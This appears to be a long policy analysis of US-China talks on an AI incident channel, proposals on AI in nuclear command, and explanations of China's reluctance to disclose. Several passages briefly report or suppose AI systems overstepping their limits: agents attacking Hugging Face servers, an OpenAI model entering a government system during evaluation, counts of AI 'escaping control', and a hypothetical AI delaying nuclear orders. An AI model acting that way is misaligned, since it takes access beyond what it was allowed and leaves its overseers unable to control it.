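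There seems to be no public record of the round taking place in November, and neither government appears to have published a result. Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI safety risks at the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, according to a Xinhua report posted on the Chinese government's website. The report mentions neither a session of the dialogue nor the channel. On 24 November, a caption to Gilad Abiri's column in the Chinese business magazine Caixin still described the dialogue as due that month.

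BigGo Finance reports that Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on "minimum guardrails" for AI, but other accounts of the meeting do not confirm this. On the same day, Trump said the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He could still accept a bilateral arrangement, but he had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

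Officials may have met quietly around the summit, the governments may have counted the leaders' own conversation as the exchange, or they may have postponed it. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes new friction over American restrictions on advanced AI chips just before the summit and expects the two leaders to meet again in Miami in December.

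Missing the November round would matter because the negotiators had left the details for then. Yuyuan Tantian's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, quotes a person involved in the Chinese side of the negotiations as saying that time was very short in September and that the two countries planned to discuss specific questions in November.

### Who answers, and what counts as an incident

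Bessent led the American side of the talks, but neither government has said which office will staff the channel. Huxiu's commentator, writing two days after the announcement, thought that China had not clearly accepted the hotline and that the idea was still at the concept stage. He also reported that the two sides disagreed about who decides what counts as a "serious national security threat". China wanted reciprocity, so that Washington could not set the threshold alone.

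Bessent gave the best public description of what each side would report. He said either government should be able to notify the other swiftly of a serious incident involving its own models. On this description, an American official would have no duty to warn Beijing about a criminal using a model from a third country. EconoTimes found nothing in the public statements about what should happen after an alert, so a government that receives one does not seem to owe a reply or even an acknowledgement. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article that EconoTimes cites, Christopher LaRoche warns that a government could mistake a technical failure for an attack unless the two sides share criteria for giving notice and an understanding of how to respond.

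Yuyuan Tantian, a Chinese outlet close to the state, argues for a fairly demanding form of transparency that goes well beyond what Bessent has described in public. Its commentary calls for the two countries to define "major risk" and severe loss of control, then settle which incidents they must report, how quickly, and what information they must share. It also calls for consequences for a government that fails to report. It argues that without notification nobody can collect cases, and that without cases nobody can learn how the risks develop.

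American specialists have suggested smaller first steps. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports on an October discussion at Brookings, where Kyle Chan of Brookings recommended "selective sharing", in which each side offers limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public, before they negotiate any disclosure rules. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment hoped the November round would produce a regular dialogue and a way to discuss fast-moving incidents that cross borders. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, rejected arms control as a framework for AI, partly because the two countries see the risks differently and partly because they lack the data.

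Chan's plan is easier to begin, and sharing published reports builds habits between officials. But it would leave the channel weakest where it is most needed, because it gives a duty officer no guidance on whether to call about an incident that nobody has published.

### Transparency, and why China accepted

Bessent described the September proposal as "moving from opaque to more transparency" between the world's two leading AI powers. Chinese experts have heard similar language about nuclear weapons since the 1990s, and many think openness benefits the stronger side. Bessent's remarks in May about American leadership and American values would have strengthened that suspicion. So would *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), in which former US officials recommended the talks because they would give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities.

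China nevertheless accepted within a week, probably in part because the agreement required it to reveal very little. Lonergan points out that the dialogue and the channel have no verification or enforcement, do not restrain either country's AI development and leave the balance of AI power as it is. Each government decides what to report. An honest report that a model had broken out of a secure test would reveal how capable the model was, but Beijing can omit such details or report nothing. Washington therefore will not know whether Chinese silence means that nothing has gone wrong.

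The argument for secrecy is also weaker for AI incidents than for nuclear weapons. China's nuclear secrecy is meant to protect a smaller force from destruction, while most AI incidents reveal no targets for a military strike. China is much closer to the United States in AI than in nuclear warheads. Bloomberg Intelligence, cited by China Daily, put the leading Chinese models about 3 per cent behind their American rivals on benchmark scores in October, compared with 15 per cent earlier in the year. Benchmark scores are a poorer measure of power than warhead counts, and outsiders can compare only the models they can test, but Chinese officials still have less reason to fear that openness about AI would reveal their side to be far weaker.

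China may even expect to receive more information than it gives. Many of the best-known recent incidents involved American systems, including the AI agents that attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. If American companies run most of the systems capable of causing serious incidents, and both sides report honestly, most of the reports would come from the United States. This would help explain why a Chinese commentary calls for deadlines and penalties. However, American incidents may be better known partly because American companies and outside researchers publish so much, and Chinese incidents may be less visible.

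The political conditions were also unusually good. Trump had already adopted Xi's phrase about "strategic stability", and a Chinese commentary, China Economic Net's *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), presents the AI dialogue as a new support for that relationship and a way to reduce misjudgement. It describes China and the United States as the two most influential economies in AI. A channel that only these two countries share has some value for leaders who want Washington to treat China as a peer, regardless of what the two sides communicate through it.

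Neither government can remove the danger alone, because neither controls every system that could cause an incident. Huxiu cites a British institute's count of 1,664 cases of AI escaping control up to August 2026, including 306 in July. EconoTimes reported that in June an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service during the company's internal training and evaluation. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the model had entered a Chinese government system, officials in Beijing would have had to decide whether it was a company's accident or an American intelligence operation, and the US government might have known no more than they did.

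That case also exposes a gap in the agreement. The September announcements contain nothing about companies reporting incidents quickly to their own authorities, but the channel depends on such reports because a government can warn its rival only about incidents it has heard of.

The channel was probably easier to agree on because it was part of economic talks. Both governments wanted those talks to continue, since they were extending a trade truce and planning tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods, and China could agree to an AI channel there without accepting an American framework for nuclear risk reduction. It also helped that the negotiators set aside the hardest dispute, controls on chip exports, which US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said were not on the agenda. China attended even though three American institutions had accused six Chinese AI companies on 8 September of "distillation",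 or training their models on the outputs of American ones.

But trade officials don't operate military networks. In China, AI is a formal responsibility of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, which also covers nuclear weapons, while in Washington responsibility is spread across several agencies. Once a vice premier has the message, he can presumably reach Xi faster than a duty officer can, but he would still need the armed forces to tell him whether it was true. And if the trade truce collapses, the AI channel could too.

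### Jiang Tianjiao's proposal for a military line

Shortly before the summit, Jiang Tianjiao, an associate professor at Fudan University, proposed a separate communication line between the two militaries for AI incidents, writing for a dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes his proposal, which also includes red lines for AI in nuclear systems. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposal.

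Jiang worries about automated exchanges in cyberspace. One country's defensive AI could detect suspicious activity and respond without waiting for a person, and the other country could take the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone has worked out what happened. On a dedicated line, the first government could say that an unusual AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation before the second treated it as deliberate.

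Jiang's proposal addresses a problem like that of Schelling's householder and burglar, who could avoid shooting each other if they could talk. It is also evidence that interest in such lines of communication is not only American. Unlike the agreed channel, his would connect the organisations that would have to decide whether they were under attack.

Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, who co-wrote *Seatbelts for Speeders*, doubts that China would answer. She points to the unanswered American calls about the balloon in 2023 and to a hierarchy that doesn't let junior officers take the initiative. She thinks nobody in the Chinese system wants to communicate with the United States until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take "days if not longer".

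Her objection is strongest against a line that works only if both sides talk. Jiang's line would mostly be used to send statements, and an American statement that an AI system had acted without orders could be useful even if nobody in Beijing replied. But if the system were Chinese, somebody in Beijing would have to make the first call, and Freeman's account of the hierarchy suggests that making a call would be harder than answering one.

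### An AI system in a nuclear command network

Suppose one country's AI system enters the network that carries orders to the other country's nuclear forces and starts delaying messages. The system's owner discovers this and calls to say nobody authorised it. The experts AsiaOne describes think the country under apparent attack might have only minutes to decide what is happening.

At a minimum, the caller has to say that the system is theirs, that no one ordered it to do this, and that they are trying to stop it. Engineers at the other end also need to know when and how the system entered the network, which parts it reached and how to remove it.

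The caller has strong reasons to withhold these answers. The system may have got in through a flaw that the caller's intelligence service has kept secret for years, and if it was there to spy, the caller must also admit the spying. Suppose Washington is calling Beijing. Chinese planners already fear an American strike on their nuclear forces, and blocking their orders would be a natural way to begin one. The call might persuade them that no attack is coming that night, but they would also learn that American software can get into their command network, which is a good reason to build more missiles.

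The receiver has reason to doubt a short call, because a real attacker would say the same thing to delay a response. How much the call should change the receiver's mind depends on how often attackers and innocent callers would each make it. The table uses invented numbers and assumes that, before any call, the receiver puts the chance that the interference is deliberate at 20 per cent.

| Chance of a call after an accident | Chance of a false call during an attack | Chance of attack, given a call | Chance of attack, given no call |
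|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 10% | 5% | 31% |
| 90% | 10% | 3% | 69% |

In the top row, an attacker is as likely to call as an innocent owner, so the call doesn't help the receiver tell them apart. A call is reassuring only if attackers rarely make one. It therefore helps if the caller gives details that an attacker is unlikely to reveal, such as the route it is using. Details that are merely accurate are less convincing. If the caller gives the exact minute when the system entered and the receiver's records agree, the caller must know about the operation, but this doesn't prove that the operation was an accident.

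The most persuasive evidence a caller could offer would be to stop the interference, since an attacker would lose by stopping. But the caller can do this only if they still control the system, so an owner who has lost control, and most needs the other side to believe the call, may be unable to prove that it is true.

The last column shows a danger of a good channel. If owners nearly always call after accidents, silence raises the receiver's estimate of the chance of an attack from 20 to 69 per cent. But the owner may be silent because a company has not told its government, or because nobody has noticed the fault. A reliable channel would therefore need a rule that silence in the first hours proves nothing, and the receiver would have to be calm enough to follow it.

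A Chinese reply could easily take longer than the crisis, since the foreign ministry needed 12 hours in 2001 and Freeman expects days. A message sent from Washington at three on a winter afternoon would reach Beijing at four in the morning. With a receipt of the kind Ruhl proposes, the American caller would know that the message had arrived, but not whether the Chinese believed it. If American satellites then detected mobile launchers leaving their bases, officers in Washington would have to guess whether China was taking a precaution or preparing to fire.

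The delay would be more dangerous if the system belonged to China. A Chinese officer who found that it had entered an American command network would need permission to admit it, and in the meantime the Americans would see the interference and hear nothing from China. Jiang suggests that a government could report an incident as still under investigation. This would be most useful here, because the message admits little and can be sent before the leadership knows what happened. An officer could send it within minutes if Beijing had approved the wording in advance. But China would have to let a fairly junior officer contact the US military without asking first, which by Freeman's account no such officer can do now.

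## Proposals on AI in nuclear command that require disclosure or shared definitions

Agreed wording would help only once an AI system was already inside a command network. Some American and Chinese experts want the two governments to agree before then on what AI may do to the other side's network, what it may do in their own, and how much each should say about it.

In November 2024 Xi and Biden affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in Lonergan). This commitment did not require either leader to disclose anything, and neither can check whether the other is keeping it.

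Many of the newer ideas come from the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue on AI. Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Jiang Tianjiao set out several of them in *Advancing human control of military AI*, a pair of Brookings papers from September 2026.

### Attacks on the other side's command network

Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications, the systems through which leaders receive warnings and send orders. According to AsiaOne, she would apply the same rule to strategically important infrastructure. She reasons that an autonomous system could malfunction or exceed its instructions, and the country it hit might not be able to tell whether the attack was deliberate. Jiang proposes a similar red line, that AI should not attack nuclear command systems autonomously or decide by itself to use nuclear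 weapons.

Under either rule, a person could still order an attack that uses AI. Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief under Biden, proposes closing this gap with a mutual pledge not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command at all. His proposal appears in Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a discussion to which two Chinese experts also contributed. Jiang's *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* (2026), a policy brief from May, suggests that the two countries refrain from attacking AI systems inside each other's nuclear command networks by any means, including *data poisoning*, which corrupts the data that a model relies on.

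| Attack on a command network | Sisson | Jiang, September | Kahl | Jiang, May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI attacks on its own authority | Banned | Banned | Banned | Banned if the target is an AI system |
| A person orders an attack that uses AI | Not banned | Not banned | Banned | Banned if the target is an AI system |
| A person attacks without using AI | Not banned | Not banned | Not banned | Banned if the target is an AI system |

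Jiang describes American "left-of-launch" operations, which would use cyberattacks or electronic warfare to disable missiles before they fire, and links them to long-standing Chinese worries about US activity in cyberspace. A US president could order such an operation without breaking either of the September rules. Those rules would reduce the risk of an accident, but China fears a deliberate US attack more.

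A suspicious Chinese official could even read Sisson's rule as permission, since a rule that only humans may order these attacks implies that humans are allowed to order them. The worry about legitimacy is more serious here than for rules about ships at sea, because Sisson's rule specifies who may start the attack. Adding a sentence that the agreement approves no attack of any kind would resolve most of this concern.

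China and the United States could both accept the September rules without revealing anything, but neither could check the other's compliance. An intrusion can look the same to its victim whether a person or a program started it, and the records that would show the difference are on the attacker's computers.

Jiang's broader rule from May would require much more disclosure. He points out that command networks may be widely distributed and include many civilian and dual-use parts, and he wants the two sides to work out how to tell these apart and avoid attacking them. To spare a relay station, an American operator has to know that it carries nuclear orders. An attacker could also use a list of such stations to choose targets, so the Chinese argument for secrecy fully applies. Protecting all military command networks would make a list unnecessary, but neither military is likely to give up that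 many targets.

### What "meaningful human control" would mean

Jiang's September paper also calls for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries don't use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy. A government could, for example, describe all three of the following hypothetical warning systems as being under human control. In the first, software flags a possible attack, officers check the warning against raw data from a different sensor, and the leader chooses among several responses. In the second, the leader sees only the software's recommendation and has 90 seconds to approve it. In the third, the software sends the order to fire unless the leader cancels it in time.

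Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing wrote that the United States could use AI to cut nuclear decision-making from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. Stanciuc (2026) reports their estimate in *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*, a summary of a New York Times review of more than 100 Chinese studies. The estimate concerns what AI might allow, and it doesn't show that Washington plans to work this way. But a leader with 90 seconds to decide would have little choice except to trust the machine.

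Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua, in his reply to Sisson, would accept nuclear command and control with a human either "in the loop", who must approve an action, or "on the loop", who supervises and can step in. The last of the imaginary systems has a human on the loop, so his standard is looser than the 2024 statement sounds, unless he is thinking of lesser tasks such as routing messages. He is stricter about proof, and thinks governments should be able to demonstrate that human control is real. In many systems that nominally have a human in charge, he writes, the person only gives formal approval.

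The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which gives the department considerable room to interpret "appropriate". Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) notes that the American side does not use the term "meaningful human control".

The unofficial experts have not settled on one vocabulary either. In the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, the American team compiled Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* and the Chinese team wrote its own, so that each could see what the other meant. In a discussion published by Brookings (2025), participants said the lack of shared definitions had limited their talks. These specialists have met since 2019 and don't have to defend a government's position, so officials will probably also find it hard to agree on a single definition.

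Beijing may also prefer to keep the term vague. In *China and the Ethics of Military AI*, Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson (2026) examine Chinese official, military and academic writing and find strategic ambiguity that helps balance international cooperation against national security. They also find that Chinese authors prioritise human control led by the Communist Party. Jiang similarly explains the 2024 commitment as securing the national leadership's absolute control by preventing "other people or machines" from making unauthorised decisions. On that understanding, whether the order comes from the national leadership matters more than how long a leader has to think. An American definition would probably give more weight to time and independent information.

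China and the United States could write a shared definition without revealing secrets, but they would have to reveal some to prove that they were complying with it. Suppose they agreed that a leader must have at least ten minutes to consider a warning. Each would be telling the other that it would not respond to an attack with nuclear weapons for ten minutes after the warning arrived. To show that it kept the rule, China would have to describe how warnings reach Xi and who checks them on the way.

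Jiang's May brief is more modest than his September paper. It asks the two governments only to compare their definitions of human control and the measures they take to maintain it. They could compare definitions without comparing measures, as the two teams of experts did. This would not bind either government, but each would at least learn what the other had promised in 2024.

### How each side tests military AI

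Kahl proposes that the two countries exchange principles for testing military AI used in surveillance, command and weapons. They would also describe how they document the testing process, but would not share code.

Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues for this kind of exchange in a November 2026 paper. The paper introduces a project to find measures on AI and nuclear weapons that Beijing might accept, and argues that AI's commercial origins can help. Because companies developed much of the technology, its standards and testing practices are already partly public, and governments can refer to them in an agreement more easily than to classified programmes.

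This is a good argument for sharing general principles, such as testing a model on data it has not seen before. China could endorse a published standard without describing any weapon. But a standard describes only how a careful organisation tests AI. Washington would also want to know whether the Rocket Force follows the standard and how its systems perform with real sensors, and neither is public.

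Results are much more sensitive than methods. Suppose a Chinese warning program mistakes a harmless event, such as a rocket launch or a large fire, for an attack once a year and misses 1 per cent of real attacks. With a setting that is more cautious about declaring an attack, it raises only one false alarm every ten years but misses 5 per cent of real attacks. If China disclosed that it had chosen the cautious setting, Americans would welcome the drop in false alarms, but they would also learn that a surprise attack was more likely to go undetected. China could publish only the rate of false alarms, but the two kinds of error are linked, as in Schelling's example of the plane and the seagull, so a specialist who knew the sensors could estimate one from the other.

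Several Chinese experts support an exchange on testing if it does not include test results. Qi Haotian of Peking University, writing in Xiao, Sun and colleagues' *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), thinks the two countries might eventually share testing practices and some safety information in a "limited and localized" way. Jiang wants the two countries to share experience of measures "that can be openly discussed". He also suggests talks on testing, kill switches and running parallel systems so that one failure cannot disable everything. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, in her reply to Sisson, lists AI safety principles and best practices among the less sensitive areas where exchanges could begin.

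Such an exchange would not be strictly verifiable. Americans could compare a Chinese document with the public standard it cites, but could not see whether anyone in a command centre follows it. The exchange might still be useful. If Chinese engineers explained that they test warning software against deliberately false data, Americans would know that the Chinese take the danger seriously, and might borrow the method.

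### Where AI is used in warning and decision support

The 2024 statement covers only the leader's decision. Before that decision, software may filter data from satellites and radars, assess whether a launch is real, and suggest responses. Afterwards, it may help transmit the orders. In his chapter of the collection by Xiao and colleagues, Qi writes that the difficulty goes beyond who controls the button, because AI is embedded at many points where people and machines work together. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan 2025) separates command and control from the wider communications network. A government could therefore truthfully say that it kept AI out of command while using it throughout the network.

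Some of these experts' proposals would be hard to carry out unless the two countries disclosed some of their uses of AI, though none of the experts asks either country for a complete list. Sun, for example, proposes dividing nuclear weapon systems and conflict scenarios into separate steps and looking for the risks at each. If the two governments did this together, each would have to say, at least roughly, where it used AI.

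China has strong reasons not to disclose how it uses AI in nuclear command. An enemy who knows that a particular program sorts satellite images can try to deceive it or corrupt its data. Disclosure by both sides would also do little to ease China's worst fear, that American AI will find its missiles. Stanciuc reports that Chinese researchers expect AI to help US forces detect, track and strike those missiles faster. The programs for this are part of intelligence and targeting, so an exchange limited to nuclear command would not cover them. Chinese officials would object that China was revealing parts of its own deterrent while learning little about the main threat to it, which would harm the strategic balance as well as secrecy.

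Each side would take less risk by naming only the steps where it does not use AI. China could say, for example, that no AI system checks whether a launch order is genuine. An attacker would learn much less from this than from a list of the programs China does use, but could work out where to look if the list of exclusions were long enough. Outsiders could not verify the statement.

A general ban is also unlikely to make the lists unnecessary. The head of the UN's disarmament research institute told the South China Morning Post that countries broadly agree on keeping AI strictly out of nuclear command and control. But in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, Sun calls a complete ban on AI in these systems unrealistic and wants the two countries to consider AI's benefits too. His position seems closer to what the two militaries are doing, since Lora Saalman of SIPRI, cited by AsiaOne, sees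 signs that both are integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems.

Some Chinese experts would rather reduce the pressure on warning systems than describe them. According to Jiang, they argue that a no-first-use policy makes nuclear command simpler and gives leaders more time. A government that intends to retaliate only after absorbing an attack doesn't need software that detects incoming missiles within seconds. This argument is sound for a country whose weapons and leaders would survive the attack. It is less convincing for China if, as the Pentagon believes, it is moving towards launch on warning, which would put Chinese officers under similar time pressure to American ones.

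### Notice of exercises and deployments

American proposals for notices about military AI predate the current talks. CNAS (2021), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, suggested standards for sharing information and notifying others about AI-enabled systems. Kahl now wants the United States and China to tell each other about peacetime exercises that involve these systems, such as drone swarms, and to share safety lessons afterwards. In the same discussion, Sun suggests advance notice of deployments, reports after operations and joint crisis simulations. His proposal would require more disclosure than any other Chinese suggestion here.

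China would reveal an exercise's time, place and general type of equipment. American satellites would probably detect much of this anyway, so Washington could check that an announced exercise took place, but it could not easily check whether AI was involved. As Kahl explains, a drone that uses AI looks much like one that doesn't, and military AI may run on the same networks as civilian software.

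AI deployments inside nuclear command would be even harder to verify, because new software in a command bunker can't be photographed. The two sides would also have to decide which changes to report. If a government updated a program every week and had to report each update, it would send its rival 52 notices a year, most of them worthless. A more useful rule would require notice only when software took over a task that a person had done. Perry World House argues that militaries absorb AI slowly, so such notices might be rare. But each would show where in the chain of command AI had replaced a human, which China would be most reluctant to disclose.

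The seat-belt objection, that safety measures encourage risky behavior, applies mainly to notices of military exercises, since announcing American drone swarms in the South China Sea could make the swarms seem routine. But China already accepts the 2014 memorandum on notification of major military activities, and the two militaries could add AI exercises to it without starting a new negotiation.

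Jiang proposes that China and the United States not put nuclear weapons on unmanned platforms, first in disputed areas such as the Taiwan Strait and the South China Sea, and eventually everywhere under a treaty. China would reveal little by agreeing. The first stage would also suit China because it would keep such American weapons away from its coast without restricting Chinese ones near the United States. Verification would be difficult, since a submerged drone with a nuclear warhead looks much like one without.

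### Declarations and disclosures compared

China may accept declarations and shared principles more readily than measures that expose its capabilities. The table orders the measures roughly by how much China would have to disclose.

| Measure | What China would reveal | Whether outsiders could check | Likely Chinese objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on autonomous attacks on nuclear command | Nothing, unless the ban lists protected networks | No | Licence for attacks that humans order |
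| Shared definition of human control | Nothing at first; command procedures if it had to prove compliance | Only the wording | Transparency, once proof is required |
| Exchange on testing | Methods, and possibly weaknesses | Only against published standards | Transparency |
| Notice of exercises and deployments | Time, place and type; for deployments, some uses of AI | Exercises partly, software hardly at all | Licence for exercises near China; transparency for deployments |
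| Disclosure of AI in warning and decision support | Systems an enemy could deceive or attack | Hardly at all | Transparency and balance |

A Chinese official could object to any of these proposals on the grounds that trust must come first. Xiao Qian, in her reply to Sisson, calls rebuilding basic mutual trust "the only viable path forward" for confidence-building measures on AI. Yet she recommends starting with academic and technical discussions of risk, so in her view the two sides can talk before they trust each other.

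China's official statements fit the hypothesis. In March 2026 its defence ministry spokesman said that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). Its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, said in Geneva in June that weapons should stay under human control. As reported, neither statement named a Chinese system or described a way to check one. Sun's advice to the two governments also fits. He expects mutual transparency on nuclear weapons to be difficult in the near term and recommends that the two governments deepen the principles they already share, which other nuclear powers could then adopt.

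Some cases don't fit China's preference for declarations. China exposed much more when it showed American scientists its weapons laboratory and test site in the early 1990s than it would by discussing test methods today. More recently, a Chinese commentator has called for mandatory reporting of AI incidents, and an expert quoted by Fudan University wants guardrails on lethal AI weapons to be "verifiable". In the collection by Xiao and colleagues, Qi lists what the two sides should tell each other during an incident, including the time, the affected sector, how confident they are about who was responsible, and the steps they have taken to contain it. These three suggestions come from outside the government. The best evidence that the preference for declarations can change is the visits of the early 1990s, because the state itself decided to allow them.

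China does not readily accept every declaration either. In 2021 a Shanghai institute and the Carnegie Endowment published a joint report on cyber threats to nuclear command. Jiang writes that an unofficial US-China dialogue called for attention to these risks, but that its points did not appear in what the two governments agreed. A pledge not to attack each other's command networks would expose no Chinese capability, but it would restrict what Chinese and American hackers could do in a war. Secrecy is therefore not Beijing's only concern. Governments find it relatively easy to disavow launch by AI, but Perry World House says they have not formally committed even to renouncing that.

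The United States behaves in much the same way. DiNapoli's *The End of the Loop* (2026) quotes a US policy barring AI that would remove the human from the president's nuclear decisions, but the United States can change that policy without consulting anyone. In February 2025 CNAS (2025) was still urging the United States to develop criteria for "exactly how and when" to keep humans in the loop on all nuclear-related processes. If those criteria did not yet exist, American officials had no detailed definition to offer China. Kahl, who favours exchanges, warns that the transparency needed to build confidence could create security vulnerabilities or fears of espionage. The Chinese spokesman's remarks in March responded to reports that the US Department of War had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI.

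Neither government appears to have formally asked the other for any disclosure about AI in nuclear command, so China has not refused one. The hypothesis rests on China's record with nuclear weapons and on what Chinese experts advise. Kahl's proposed exchange of testing principles would test it fairly, because experts at Tsinghua, Peking and Fudan universities have all supported some version of the idea and the Pentagon would have to disclose as much as the Chinese military.

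## Explanations of China's reluctance compared

Scholars have offered four explanations for China's reluctance to reduce risks in the ways Washington proposes: military weakness, the use of talks as political leverage, a wish to exploit uncertainty in crises, and a party hierarchy in which subordinates may not answer foreigners. If Beijing turned down an exchange of AI testing principles, for example, outsiders would still disagree about the reason. Each explanation has different implications for when China would cooperate more.

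| Explanation | China should become more willing when | In a crisis, China should |
|---|---|---|
| Military weakness | It is confident that its forces would survive an attack | Guard information about its forces, but talk if it fears an attack |
| Political leverage | Washington respects its core interests | Withhold contact until Washington makes a political gesture |
| Exploiting uncertainty | A crisis threatens to get out of hand | Stay silent as long as silence brings an advantage |
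| Party hierarchy | The top leader has approved the contact in advance | Answer late, whoever is calling and whatever the subject |

### Wu's account of military weakness

Wu's 2025 article in *International Security*, *Keeping Pace with the Times*, makes the fullest case that weakness explains China's reluctance. His summary of the article begins with nuclear threats. The United States threatened China during the Korean War and again in the two Taiwan Strait crises of the 1950s. Chinese leaders decided in January 1955 to build a bomb, and when China first tested one in 1964, its government presented it as an answer to American "nuclear blackmail". The Soviet Union also threatened China during the border clashes of 1969.

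China's early experience of arms control was no better. In 1963 Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and tried without success to bring China in. The treaty still allowed underground tests, but China had not yet tested a nuclear weapon at all. Premier Zhou Enlai called the treaty "a huge swindle", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why a Trump-Xi Nuclear Breakthrough at APEC Is Unlikely*. Later American and Soviet proposals to restrict testing seemed to Beijing to follow the same pattern of the superpowers finishing their own tests and then writing rules for everyone else.

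China signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996. By then the United States had carried out 1,050 nuclear tests and China 45. Wu argues that the treaty froze this gap and kept China's weapons at a low technical level, especially in reliability and the design of new warheads.

Wu concludes from this history that China's arms control tradition mainly serves to protect the modernisation of its armed forces. The tradition puts building the ability to retaliate ahead of reassurance and risk reduction, and it relies on secrecy. Wu separates limits on weapons, which most people consider unrealistic while China's arsenal is so much smaller, from confidence-building and risk-reduction measures such as launch notices. China's reluctance about launch notices is harder to explain, because they would not require it to give up any missiles. Wu argues that Beijing learned to see every kind of arms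 control as a way for strong countries to keep China weak.

Hu Bo of Peking University, whom Freeman and McFarland cite, extends the argument to crisis management. He says the United States and the Soviet Union were militarily balanced but the United States and China are not, so China cannot act as openly and freely when it negotiates or builds crisis-management mechanisms. Wu's account leaves a gap here, because a hotline does not expose missiles, and Hu's argument helps fill it. But Hu does not say clearly what a weaker state would lose by using a hotline.

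Chinese specialists write as if China's weakness were the problem. CNA surveyed about four dozen Chinese military and civilian publications, mostly from 2017 to 2022. The specialists writing in them argue that stability between unequal powers lasts only if the stronger power does not undermine the weaker one's ability to retaliate, and that otherwise the weaker power has to build more weapons. None of them wanted China to match the United States overall.

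The historical record supports the explanation less well. In 1982, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, China said it would consider joining arms control talks once the United States and the Soviet Union had cut their arsenals in half. The US stockpile is now more than 80 per cent below its level at the end of the Cold War, and China still asks for deeper cuts. Wu could reply that precise conventional weapons and missile defences now threaten China more than the number of American warheads does. That is a reasonable reply, but it means that China was waiting for something other than the cuts it had asked for.

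China also talked to Washington when it was far weaker than it is now. In the 1950s it had no nuclear weapons, and by some counts President Eisenhower threatened it with nuclear attack eight times. Freeman and McFarland recount that the two governments still quietly held regular talks, which were sometimes little more than shouting matches but helped at several dangerous moments. Weakness evidently did not stop China from talking then, so it better explains why China won't reveal or limit its forces than why it is reluctant to talk.

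### Nuclear learning, and what Wu asks of Washington

Wu thinks the tradition can change, and he wants Beijing to change it. In an earlier Chinese article on the US-Soviet negotiations, he wrote that some Chinese participation in arms control "may be inevitable" as the country's forces grew. He now calls the process that could lead to this *nuclear learning*. Chinese leaders and officials would stop seeing arms control mainly as a means of restraining China, and come to see that nuclear powers share an interest in avoiding war and that reassuring a rival can serve that interest. Wu suggests that they learn from China's own experience, the Cold War and the war in Ukraine.

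Much of this learning would take place in unofficial dialogues. These have trained young Chinese scholars, and at Track 1.5 meetings officers of China's missile force could gain confidence for official talks by watching foreigners discuss nuclear weapons. In 2019 the Pentagon stopped supporting Track 1.5 meetings because the official talks were making no progress. On Wu's theory this was a mistake, since the unofficial meetings were preparing the people needed for official talks.

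Some dialogues have continued. On 9 and 10 November 2026, former American officials met Chinese experts and former officials in Beijing for the third in a series of talks on reviews in which a country looks for weaknesses in its own safeguards against accidental or unauthorised launch. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *NTI-Led Delegation Advances U.S.-China Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue in Beijing* reports that they worked on principles for such reviews and compared views on the risks AI might add. Such reviews suit a government that dislikes disclosure, because each country could carry out its own and keep the findings secret.

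Wu's theory is weakest on how ideas pass from experts to leaders. Most Chinese experts seem to know little about nuclear decisions, and the Rocket Force purges may have removed some of the officers who had learned most from foreigners. Scholars could therefore come to value reassurance long before the people who command the missiles do.

Wu also sets conditions for the United States. It should stop trying to pressure or humiliate China into talks, an approach the first Trump administration tried in 2020 without result. It should hold back its offensive and defensive strategic weapons, accept mutual vulnerability, and help China become confident that it can retaliate. He thinks Chinese strategists are unlikely to see risk reduction as a shared interest until they believe China's forces can survive a first strike.

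An American official might object that Washington would have to make concessions first, in return for a change of mind that nobody can guarantee. Wu says any arrangement should also meet American expectations for risk reduction, but he doesn't specify what China would do in return or when. Rust is more hopeful, because he thinks China refuses only "one-sided terms".

### Zhao's political explanation and its difficulty

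Zhao gives more weight to politics. If Beijing puts the political relationship first, it can also use nuclear talks as leverage, offering them when Washington respects China's core interests and withdrawing them when it doesn't.

Zhao writes in *China and America Are Courting Nuclear Catastrophe* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) that China's leaders see recent events as proof that a stronger arsenal earns American respect. Since Trump's return to office, the United States has been more careful about Taiwan and more interested in a stable relationship built on business deals.

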